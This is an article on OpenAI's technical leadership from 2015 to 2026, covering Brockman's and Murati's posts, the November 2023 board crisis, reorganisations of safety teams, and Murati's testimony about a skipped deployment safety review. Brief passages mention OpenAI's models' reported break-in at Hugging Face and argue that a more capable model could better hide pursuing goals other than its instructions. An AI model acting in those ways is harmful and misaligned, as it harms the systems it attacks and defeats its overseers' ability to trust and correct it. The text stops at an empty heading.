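# OpenAI's chief technology officers and presidents, 2015 to 2026

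## Who held the posts from 2015 to September 2024

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the GPT language models and ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Since 2019, most of its staff have worked for a business controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI has had two chief technology officers (CTOs). Greg Brockman was CTO from the founding until May 2022, when he became president, a post he still holds. Mira Murati succeeded him as CTO and served until September 2024.

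A CTO is the executive in charge of a company's technical work, and in most companies decides what the engineers build, with which methods and people, and when the result is good enough to use. The title "president" has no settled meaning. A president usually ranks below the chief executive and does whatever work the company wants from the post, which at OpenAI in 2022 was writing code and helping to set strategy. The board chair heads the board of directors and runs its meetings, but does not manage the company. The board as a whole appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. At OpenAI, the controlling board is the nonprofit's. OpenAI says that under its present structure the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also appoints all the company's directors.

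| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| CTO | Greg Brockman | December 2015 to May 2022 |
| CTO | Mira Murati | May 2022 to September 2024, with a break in November 2023 |
| President | Greg Brockman | Since May 2022, with a break in November 2023 and leave from August to November 2024 |
| Board chair | Sam Altman and Elon Musk, jointly | From December 2015; Musk left the board in February 2018 |
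| Board chair | Greg Brockman | From March 2019 at the latest to 17 November 2023 |
| Board chair | Bret Taylor | Since November 2023 |
| Chief executive | Sam Altman | Since March 2019, with a break in November 2023 |
| Interim chief executive | Mira Murati | 17 to 19 November 2023 |
| Interim chief executive | Emmett Shear | From 19 November 2023 until Altman's return |

### Brockman as CTO

OpenAI announced its launch on 11 December 2015, with Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, as research director and Brockman, formerly CTO of the payments company Stripe, as CTO (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Musk were co-chairs, and OpenAI named no chief executive. Both co-chairs had other organisations to run (Altman the start-up investor Y Combinator, Musk Tesla and SpaceX), so Sutskever and Brockman largely ran the laboratory day to day.

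Sutskever handled the science, while Brockman handled the engineering, much of the hiring and much of the public speaking. Brockman had recruited the founding team, which at first worked out of his living room. He led OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments for reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial, error and reward. He also led the project to apply reinforcement learning to Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. In 2017 he appeared as CTO on Y Combinator's podcast episode *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* with Szymon Sidor, a research scientist, to discuss a bot the two had worked on. During 2018 OpenAI's bots beat a human team from the 99.95th percentile, according to the nonprofit's tax return for that year, which is reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*.

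In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman introduced himself as co-founder and CTO to a Senate subcommittee at a hearing on "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". He was also a witness before a House committee in June 2018.

In a small research laboratory like OpenAI, the CTO could still be one of the programmers. Other people mostly directed the researchers. The nonprofit's 2018 return listed Sutskever and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of the rival laboratory Anthropic) as research directors, and Brockman as "Director/CTO". OpenAI also had very little to sell. In March 2019 it had around 100 employees working on capabilities, safety and policy, and OpenAI (2019) wrote that it could build the most value by developing new technologies, "not commercial products".

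### The changes of May 2022

By 2022 OpenAI had products and paying partners, and it needed someone to coordinate research and product work. On 5 May, Altman announced four leadership changes in *OpenAI leadership team update* (2022). Brockman became president and Murati became CTO. Brad Lightcap, who already oversaw finance, legal affairs, staffing and operations, became chief operating officer and took on more of the commercial strategy. Chris Clark took charge of the nonprofit's operations.

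OpenAI created the presidency to suit Brockman. Altman called it "a new role" and explained that Brockman was already good at combining "personal coding contributions on our critical path" with company strategy. A project's critical path is the chain of tasks that determines when it finishes, so Brockman was programming where delays would matter most. Altman said Brockman was then focused on training the company's flagship systems.

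Murati had joined in 2018 as vice president of applied AI and partnerships. By Altman's account, she had led research, product and partnerships for the previous 18 months, since about November 2020. Most recently she had brought the three together for the release of DALL·E, which makes images from written descriptions. She had therefore been leading much of what a CTO normally leads while Brockman held the title. Altman presented her new title as a reflection of this work and did not describe any new duties.

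The new titles matched the work more closely, though an outsider could easily assume that the CTO wrote code and the president managed the technical organisation, when the reverse was true. Murati, as CTO, ran that organisation and handled questions about research priorities and product timing. Brockman, the president and historically the more senior of the two, worked directly on the models and had a share in strategy, but had fewer departments to run.

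Altman did not include safety among the functions he credited to Murati in 2022. By November 2023, OpenAI (2023) described her as the leader of the company's "research, product, and safety functions". It is unclear whether the safety teams had moved under her in the meantime or Altman had counted them as part of research. In both cases, the CTO was responsible for safety work as well as products by the end of 2023.

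### When Brockman became board chair

Brockman was also chair of the board, which Altman did not mention in the May 2022 announcement. He had been chair for at least three years by then, so the position did not come with the presidency.

The date Brockman became chairman is less certain. The nonprofit's filing for 2016 did not list him as a director, but he was one by the end of 2017. Y Combinator was still introducing Altman as co-chairman in November 2017. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) listed the remaining directors as Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, but did not name a chair. On 11 March 2019, OpenAI listed Brockman as "Chairman & CTO" when it announced its for-profit arm, and VentureBeat reported both titles the same day. Brockman most likely became chairman in the 13 months after Musk left.

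Two other documents do not establish when Brockman became chairman. He appears only as co-founder and CTO on the witness list for the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a hearing on 26 June. That is consistent with his becoming chairman later, but a witness list may omit board seats. The 2018 tax return calls him "Chairman and Co-Founder" in a passage about events of that year, but Clark signed the return in November 2019, when Brockman had certainly been chairman for at least eight months. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the membership year by year from filings and archived web pages but does not give the date Brockman became chairman.

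The nonprofit's tax returns can also mislead on the word "president", because Brockman's presidency is at the operating company. The returns collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* list Altman as the nonprofit's president from 2018 to 2023. They list Brockman as director and CTO up to 2021 and only as a director for 2022.

As CTO, and later as president, Brockman worked for Altman, the chief executive, but he also chaired the board, which could dismiss Altman. Murati does not appear among the directors in any of these records. From May 2022 she managed the research and the products but had no board vote, while Brockman chaired the board and wrote code.

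### November 2023

Brockman chaired the board, but OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had resigned earlier in 2023, which by Loeber's count reduced the board from nine members to six, so four votes were enough. The six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner of Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

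On Friday 17 November those four removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and made Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI's announcement said that Brockman would be "stepping down as chairman of the board" but would stay in his job, reporting to the chief executive, who was now Murati. This understated what had happened, because the four had acted without Brockman's knowledge and had removed him from the board as well as the chair. Fortune (2023) wrote that OpenAI had "stripped" him of the title. Giles (2023), in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*, reported that Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's removal.

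Saturday 18 November brought talks about Altman's return and no change of post.

On Sunday 19 November Murati was planning to rehire both men, according to Fortune. That night Sutskever told the staff that Altman would not be coming back and that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, would take over as interim chief executive. Murati had held the post for a little over two days. Shear's tenure was also short, so the nonprofit's return for 2023 shows pay of only $3,720 for him as chief executive. The return does not list Murati as an officer.

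On Monday 20 November, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down. Neither man took up his Microsoft post, because negotiations over the posts at OpenAI continued through Tuesday.

Early on Wednesday 22 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Fortune (2023) reported that the new board would have three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to keep a seat. OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November, and Fortune (2023) noted that Murati was CTO again. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI,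 Murati testified that Altman had "undermined" her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Brockman's position was the least defined of the three. In the messages that Altman and Taylor sent to staff, Altman restored Murati to her post, giving her title, named her first in the leadership team, and said that he and Murati would work together on the research plan and safety. He gave Brockman no title and left him out of that list. Altman wrote that he and Brockman were "partners in running this company" and had "never quite figured out how to communicate that on the org chart". Taylor welcomed back all three as the people leading the company. Capital Brief's *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO* reported that Brockman had returned as president.

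Formally, Brockman was a president with a coding job and, since 17 November, no seat on the board. Altman described him as close to a joint head of the company, and the remark is worth taking literally. Their partnership did not depend on any post, so Brockman's title is a weak guide to how much say he had in any given decision.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI also added three new directors (Fortune, 2024). Brockman did not regain his seat, and OpenAI does not list him as a director today. He was again a senior executive under Altman, but had no formal power over Altman's job.

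### The departures of 2024

In August 2024 Brockman said he was taking a sabbatical. Fortune (2024) reported this on 6 August, along with the departures of John Schulman, another co-founder, and Peter Deng, the vice president of consumer product. Citing a count by TechCrunch, Fortune said that three of the eleven founders were still at the company. Brockman remained president during his sabbatical and returned in November.

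Murati announced her resignation on 25 September 2024, while OpenAI's president was on leave. She said she was leaving because she wanted the chance to "do my own exploration". Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced their departures the same day. OpenAI split Murati's duties among several executives instead of appointing another CTO.

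## How the technical duties were divided after Murati left

Murati oversaw research, product and safety, and nobody at OpenAI has overseen all three since she left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Brockman now lead most of the technical work. Chen oversees research and the safety teams, while Brockman runs the products, the sales strategy and the computing infrastructure. OpenAI took nearly two years and several reorganisations to arrive at this division.

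| Duty | Late 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, under Altman | The same pair; Chen becomes chief research officer in March | No reported change |
| Product engineering | Kevin Weil and Srinivas Narayanan, under Altman | From September, Vijaye Raji under Fidji Simo, and Narayanan under Brad Lightcap | Brockman, under Altman: temporarily from April, permanently from May |
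| Computing infrastructure | Altman's September note names nobody | Brockman, under Altman | Brockman, under Altman |
| Safety review before deployment | Johannes Heidecke succeeds Lilian Weng as head of safety systems | Heidecke's teams test models, an advisory group recommends, management decides | From July, Saachi Jain under Mia Glaese, who reports to Chen; management still decides |

### Altman takes over the technical leaders

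Altman announced the first division of duties on the day Murati resigned, in a note to staff published in Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup*. Chen became senior vice president of research and would lead the researchers together with Pachocki, the chief scientist. Altman had long planned for Chen to succeed Bob McGrew, though not so soon. Weil, the chief product officer, and Narayanan continued to lead the Applied team, which turned research into products. Matt Knight became chief information security officer, a job he had effectively been doing for some time. Josh Achiam took the new post of head of mission alignment, in which he would work across the company to keep its parts and culture suited to the mission.

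All six were to report to Altman, the chief executive. He wrote that he had spent most of the past year on the non-technical side of OpenAI and now looked forward to spending most of his time on the technical and product side. In effect, he removed the CTO's layer of management and filled that role himself, so disputes between research and product that Murati would once have settled now went to him.

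In his note, Altman did not mention computing infrastructure or Brockman, who was on leave, and he named nobody to review the safety of new models. Achiam's brief was wider and vaguer than a safety post, though his title sounds like one. The safety systems team tested models and built their safeguards, and Heidecke took over that team later in 2024.

In March 2025 OpenAI said that it did not plan to hire another CTO. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO’s role as Altman focuses on research and products* reported that OpenAI had promoted Chen to chief research officer and given him the added task of getting research into products faster. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took on more of the daily running of the business, including expansion abroad and partnerships with companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which left Altman more time for research and products. Bloomberg's reporter expected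 Chen to have a large say when safety and release dates conflicted, and that role became part of the organisation chart in 2026.

### Two partial CTOs

OpenAI brought back the CTO title in September 2025 and divided it between two people. It had by then set up its Applications division under Fidji Simo, formerly chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. In *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, which makes tools for testing product changes, and that Raji, Statsig's founder, would become CTO of Applications under Simo. Raji was to head product engineering for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, including the systems the products run on. Narayanan became CTO of B2B Applications, the products for business customers, under Lightcap.

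Each man ran engineering for one group of products and reported to an executive who reported to Altman, so neither job was much like Murati's. Chen and Pachocki continued to lead research.

Narayanan held the post for about seven months. Quartz reported that he announced his departure in April 2026, on the same day as Weil, who had gone on to run a programme called OpenAI for Science, and Bill Peebles, who had led the video app Sora. OpenAI had already closed Sora to save money and computing power, and it was folding Weil's programme into other teams. Lightcap, the executive above Narayanan, had by then left the operating job for a loosely defined "special projects" role.

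Raji's present position is less clear. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) does not include him in its August list of that year's departures, so he was probably still at OpenAI then. But Simo has left, and reports of the product reorganisation that followed name other people as its leaders. If Raji is still CTO of Applications, he most likely answers to Brockman or one of Brockman's deputies.

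### Brockman's growing remit

According to Fortune, Brockman had planned to stay away until the end of 2024, but he returned in November. For the next year or so he worked mainly on computing, including Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes him telling reporters in July 2026 that in the previous year he had been "very focused" on "the compute side and on the model execution side". This work gave him considerable influence over everyone else's plans, because training new models and serving existing ones use the same limited supply of chips.

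Brockman took over product temporarily when Simo went on medical leave in early April 2026. In May OpenAI made the arrangement permanent, although it then still expected Simo to return. TNW's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* described a single organisation for ChatGPT, Codex and the interface through which outside developers use the models. Thibault Sottiaux, who had built Codex, took charge of the core product for consumers, businesses and developers. Nick Turley, who had run ChatGPT as it grew to more than 900 million weekly users, moved to products for businesses. Brockman also kept responsibility for the data centres.

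Simo announced on 9 July that she was stepping down because of a chronic illness. She stayed on as a part-time adviser, and OpenAI did not plan to replace her. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) cited a CNBC report that called Brockman the new second-in-command and a Bloomberg report that Simo's duties would go to Brockman, chief financial officer Sarah Friar and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon. Brockman also took on go-to-market strategy, or how OpenAI sells its products and to whom, according to Zeff's *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

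By August, Brockman oversaw all product strategy, the consumer business (including its health, shopping and personal-finance features), advertising, data science, growth and core infrastructure, according to Hayden Field, a reporter interviewed for The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. Field described these as the four arms of the company and said Brockman controlled all of them, which slightly overstates his role. Chen and Pachocki still led research, Friar led finance and Kwon led strategy. All three areas are important at a company that depends on its research and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

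Lightcap announced on August 11 that he was leaving after eight years to start something new. Two days later, news broke that Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, was leaving too. She had been covering for both Lightcap and Simo, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). Dali Rajic, previously president and chief operating officer of the cybersecurity company Wiz, succeeded her. Dresser wrote that the decision to leave was hers, but The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, published in November, reports that Brockman telephoned her and told her that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end. The two accounts could both be partly true, since executives who are pushed out often get to announce it themselves. If The Information is right, Brockman was by then removing senior executives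 as well as taking over the work of those who left.

Altman created the presidency in 2022 around Brockman's programming, and The Information's organisation chart, updated on 16 July 2026, still describes him as spending most of his time writing code. Field, however, called him the day-to-day operational leader, and Brockman's own account in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September, supports Field. Asked how long he had kept coding after becoming CTO of Stripe, he answered "probably for almost another decade", which runs to the early or middle 2020s. He also described learning to move a team forward without being "hands on keyboard", and said that giving up coding had been difficult and that he hoped to have another long coding session one day. The chart's description is probably left over from an earlier version.

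### Safety review and the power to stop a release

The safety posts changed hands in the same months, starting with mission alignment. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Achiam's mission alignment team, moved its members to other work and made him "chief futurist" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The team had lasted 16 months. Achiam told colleagues in July that he was leaving, and OpenAI does not seem to have appointed anyone else to lead mission alignment.

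Heidecke's departure became known the same week. In a memo that Zeff quoted, Chen wrote that all the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

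Safety staff who sit with the researchers can influence a model during training, when changes are easier to make than in the week before launch. But TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* raises the objection that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Chen is now responsible both for producing stronger models and for the people who judge whether those models are dangerous. When those responsibilities conflict, the safety staff must persuade their own boss.

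The head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, lost that role at about the same time. OpenAI had hired him from Anthropic in February 2026 to run the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both sides describe similar arrangements, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, so much of the dispute is about the word "disbanded". OpenAI added that all of these leaders report to Jain, whom it now called "our head of safety", without "interim". Scandinaro still works at OpenAI, on the narrower subject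 of AI systems that improve themselves. It is unclear whether anyone has replaced him as head of preparedness.

Other safety staff left over the summer. Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, left in July. In August, Axios, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year.

Jain runs the safety teams day to day, under Glaese and Chen, but none of the three makes the final decision on a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs, and "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and is the main check outside management. OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, with the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter as chair, and gave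 it authority to delay a release over safety concerns.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds a rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level until further measures bring the risk down. This is stricter than a recommendation, but its effect depends on the people who assess the risk, because the framework describes that assessment as a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. Altman, as chief executive, heads the management that makes the decision, and Brockman runs the products whose release depends on it.

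The process has slowed OpenAI down at least once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, linked a slower pace of development to its models' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. This matters for judging the new structure, because the slowdown would be good evidence that Jain's teams have influence if they forced it on a reluctant management, but much weaker evidence if Altman chose it during a public scandal.

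Since then OpenAI has moved some of the checks earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model had to pass one review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. The earlier reviews are part of Chen's area, so he has gained more safety responsibility than the July memo alone suggests.

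### Focus, or dependence on one executive

Brockman defends the product changes as a matter of focus. He told Stratechery that OpenAI has to "really prune" because the field is crowded, the technology is moving quickly and computing power is short. He gave Sora as an example of impressive technology that was not a priority. He also said that the right team for one phase of a company may be wrong for the next, and that OpenAI had built up "management debt" which it had since worked off.

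The shortage of computing power is a decent argument for putting one executive in charge of both the products and the data centres, who can decide which products get capacity without months of bargaining between divisions. Sora had been costing about a million dollars a day to run, according to a TechCrunch report that Quartz cited, and Brockman has said that OpenAI lacks the capacity even for a personal assistant and Codex together. The argument is weaker for research. Field reported that researchers complain of getting too little computing power while the product side wants all of it. Brockman now runs the infrastructure and also leads one of the two groups competing for it, which leaves Altman as the only executive above both.

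The opposite worry is that too much depends on Brockman just as OpenAI prepares for an IPO that, according to Forlini, could value it at more than $1 trillion. In May, TNW asked whether one person could run both product strategy and infrastructure at that scale, and Brockman has taken on more since. Field's sources said that some executive turnover is normal before an IPO, but that so many exits in so short a time were unusual and looked bad.

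The exits are poor evidence of a purge. Simo left because of illness, and Kate Rouch, the marketing chief, left while undergoing cancer treatment. Forlini thought Lightcap might have made a lot of money in a recent buyout of employees' shares, which would make leaving easier. Dresser is the only one Brockman reportedly told to leave, although an anonymous source described the departures to Axios as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders. Field did not think Brockman had a master plan either. Brockman gained much of his power because others left and OpenAI did not replace them.

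Continuity is the less convincing part of the case for Brockman. He has been at OpenAI since the beginning, but Sottiaux and Turley have held their present jobs only since May and Rajic only since August, so continuity depends mostly on him. When Simo fell ill in April, OpenAI could hand the product organisation to a president who already knew the company and its computing plans. When Brockman went on leave, Murati was still there to run the technical organisation, but nobody below Altman now appears to cover enough of Brockman's work to take it over at short notice.

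## Mira Murati's views on safety and deployment

As CTO, Murati argued that the public should get AI models early and in stages, that labs should work on safety and capability together, and that governments should get involved before the technology matured. Her sworn testimony suggests she took pre-release review seriously in at least one case. She was less forthcoming when an interviewer asked how OpenAI made its products.

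### The case for early and gradual release

Murati set out many of her views on safety and deployment in an interview for TIME's *The Creator of ChatGPT Thinks AI Should Be Regulated* (2023), which Fortune (2023) dates to 5 February, about two months after ChatGPT came out. She said OpenAI had felt "some trepidation" about releasing the chatbot, and that a developer who opens a system to as many people as possible will "definitely get surprised" by the good and bad things people do with it.

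The argument for iterative deployment starts from that surprise. A laboratory can test a model only for the uses its staff think of. If the public will find other uses, it is better for them to do so with a weak model, where a mistake does limited harm, than with a strong one that nobody outside the laboratory has tried. Murati thought the form of the product also helped. OpenAI chose dialogue for ChatGPT because users can challenge a wrong answer, which gives the model feedback.

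The argument depends on the developer having time to learn from each release before the next. A successful release can shorten that time by attracting competitors and investment. TIME noted that after ChatGPT appeared, Google issued a "code red" and Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

Murati made her most developed argument about safety research in a talk at Dartmouth College in June 2024. She said that intelligence and safety go together because a more capable system is easier to direct, much as a clever dog is easier to train than a dull one. On this view, a laboratory that held back capability to work on safety would be studying systems too weak to follow the instructions that matter. This is a good point about models that fail because they misunderstand instructions, but it does not help with a model that understands them and pursues something else, since greater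 ability would also make it better at hiding this.

Murati argued for regulation because OpenAI was "a small group of people" and needed far more outside input, "definitely regulators and governments and everyone else". She also wanted philosophers, social scientists and artists involved. When TIME asked whether regulators might be getting involved too soon and slowing innovation, she said it was "not too early". Fortune observed that executives do not normally ask for more regulation of their own industries. But Murati proposed no particular rule in the interview, and a general call for regulation puts little burden on a company. In August 2024, while she was still CTO, Jason Kwon wrote on OpenAI's behalf to oppose a California bill on the safety of frontier models, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. It is unclear what part Murati had in the company's position.

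### Training data and creative jobs

In March 2024 Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal asked Murati what data OpenAI had used to train Sora, its video generator. Murati said it was publicly available and licensed data. Asked whether that included videos from YouTube, Facebook or Instagram, she said she was not sure. After the interview she confirmed that the licensed data included material from Shutterstock, a stock-image company.

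Critics found it hard to believe that the CTO did not know what was in the training data, and thought it worse if she did not. Her vagueness could have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI was already facing copyright suits that gave its executives reason to say little about training data. But outsiders cannot give useful input on a system without being told what went into it, so the interview is hard to reconcile with what she had told TIME a year earlier.

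In a talk at Dartmouth, Murati said that some creative jobs might disappear, but "maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place" if what they produced was not very good. Many artists and writers took this as contempt from a company that had trained its models on their work. She replied in a post on X that AI would automate some tasks, such as writing online advertisements and making generic images, and distinguished these from creative work of lasting value. Her reply softened her tone more than it changed her position, since people also earn a living making generic images.

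That same month Musk called the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's iPhones "creepy spyware". Murati replied at a Fortune dinner, "That's his opinion. Obviously I don't think so" (Kopytoff, 2024, *OpenAI's Mira Murati fires back at Elon Musk*).

### The dispute over the deployment safety board

Much of what is known about Murati's conduct inside OpenAI comes from Musk's lawsuit. Musk sued in 2024. He accused Altman, OpenAI, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026) and sought $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers said Musk was trying to damage a competitor (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios,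 *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), on what a Bloomberg interviewer later called a technicality that left the alleged betrayal undecided.

*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports on Murati's video deposition, which the court watched on 6 May. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, which reviewed risky OpenAI releases before they went out. She then spoke to Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and found that what he and Altman were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the board reviewed the model. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No".

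The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023. The name comes from the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of sworn testimony from October 2025, though press accounts had already named it. The lawyers questioned Sutskever about a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the deployment safety board) in his memo to the directors. Windows Central, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, described a screenshot, reportedly from Murati's Slack channel, in which Altman relayed the supposed legal advice.

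Most of the evidence in these sources comes from Murati, so they provide limited independent confirmation. Sutskever testified that she had supplied all the screenshots in that section, that he had not spoken to Kwon and that he did not know whether the review took place. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati did have firsthand knowledge, and if Windows Central describes the screenshot correctly, there is a written record of Altman's part of the story. The evidence for Kwon's part is Murati's testimony and press reports that he denied giving the advice.

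Peters writes that Altman "lied" to Murati, but in the quoted testimony Murati said only that his statement was untrue. Altman could have misunderstood Kwon or mistaken a tentative opinion for a firm one.

Altman testified on 12 May, and Axios reported that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and former director Helen Toner to attack his credibility. It is unclear whether Altman answered the specific charge about the legal advice. The nearest thing to a defence came when Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever whether he knew if Kwon had really been disturbed by the episode, and whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. Sutskever had no firsthand knowledge of either, which makes him a poor witness on the matter but does not contradict Murati.

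Murati's conduct here matched her stated views. She had an excuse to skip the review, but she checked it and had the review done. The danger from the model was probably small. The blogger thezvi thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, but writes in *OpenAI #12* that skipping the board for GPT-4 Turbo would not have been a crazy decision. It is more worrying that the review might not have happened if Murati had taken Altman's word.

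Other reviews failed. According to thezvi's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Altman said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, which TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists among the red flags for OpenAI's directors. Murati was CTO for at least part of this period, but it is unclear what she knew about either case. One intervention over GPT-4 Turbo is therefore weak evidence that she made the review process reliable.

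### Murati's part in Altman's removal

Murati had been complaining about Altman's management for more than a year before the directors removed him. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, describes a document dated 30 September 2022 that Murati apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people produced "chaos and churn", and that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything fast. She objected to hearing about his concerns from other people. She complained that the company's most cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how the company reached it.

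Murati also objected that Altman and the other executives disagreed about the importance of the Applied team, which built products. She wanted an orderly company with clear priorities, and none of these objections was an argument for releasing less. In her deposition she called her criticism "completely management related", which is hard to reconcile with the view that she led a safety faction against Altman.

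By 2023 the complaints had reached the directors. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his 52-page memo came from Murati. The memo also said, on weaker evidence, that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was recounting a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

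According to thezvi's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, Murati told the board that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. The summary says Altman then brought the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with Murati until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. Neither claim comes from sworn testimony.

In her deposition, Murati said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times reports that she accused him of "creating chaos" and setting executives against one another. Bloomberg Government reports that she said Musk created the chaos, which is probably a mistake, given what she had written to Altman in 2022.

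Yet she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and her conduct after the removal supports this. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning, about how he might return. She sent her best-known message, "Sam this is very bad", when he asked how the talks with the board were going. She told him she hoped that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this". She was the first to sign the employees' letter calling on the board to resign, and that Monday she texted Microsoft's CTO that they were close to getting the resignations.

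Toner accused Murati of helping to cause the removal and then disowning it. She testified that Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and had not realised "that she was the wind". By Toner's account, Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not see that her own support would have done much to legitimize it. Toner also said that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision.

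Murati explained her actions in a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, transcribed as *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (2026). She said the board had asked her for feedback, and she stands by what she told them. She took the interim post at the directors' request, then saw that their decision might destroy the company and acted to keep the team together. With hindsight, she said, she would have "paused more on understanding the transition plan", because there was none. She thinks OpenAI would "quite likely" have imploded if she had not acted. In the deposition, she had described a "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

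Much of this is persuasive. An executive can report a boss's failings without wanting the board to dismiss him overnight, and nearly all the staff were threatening to leave. According to thezvi, the directors did not tell Murati why they had removed Altman when they asked her to replace him, partly to protect her as a source. But her explanation does not address Toner's complaint about silence. By early Monday, she told Altman, the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". She still put her name first on a letter accusing them of undermining the mission, and hundreds of colleagues signed it without hearing from her that she had supplied some of the case against Altman.

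### The releases of 2024

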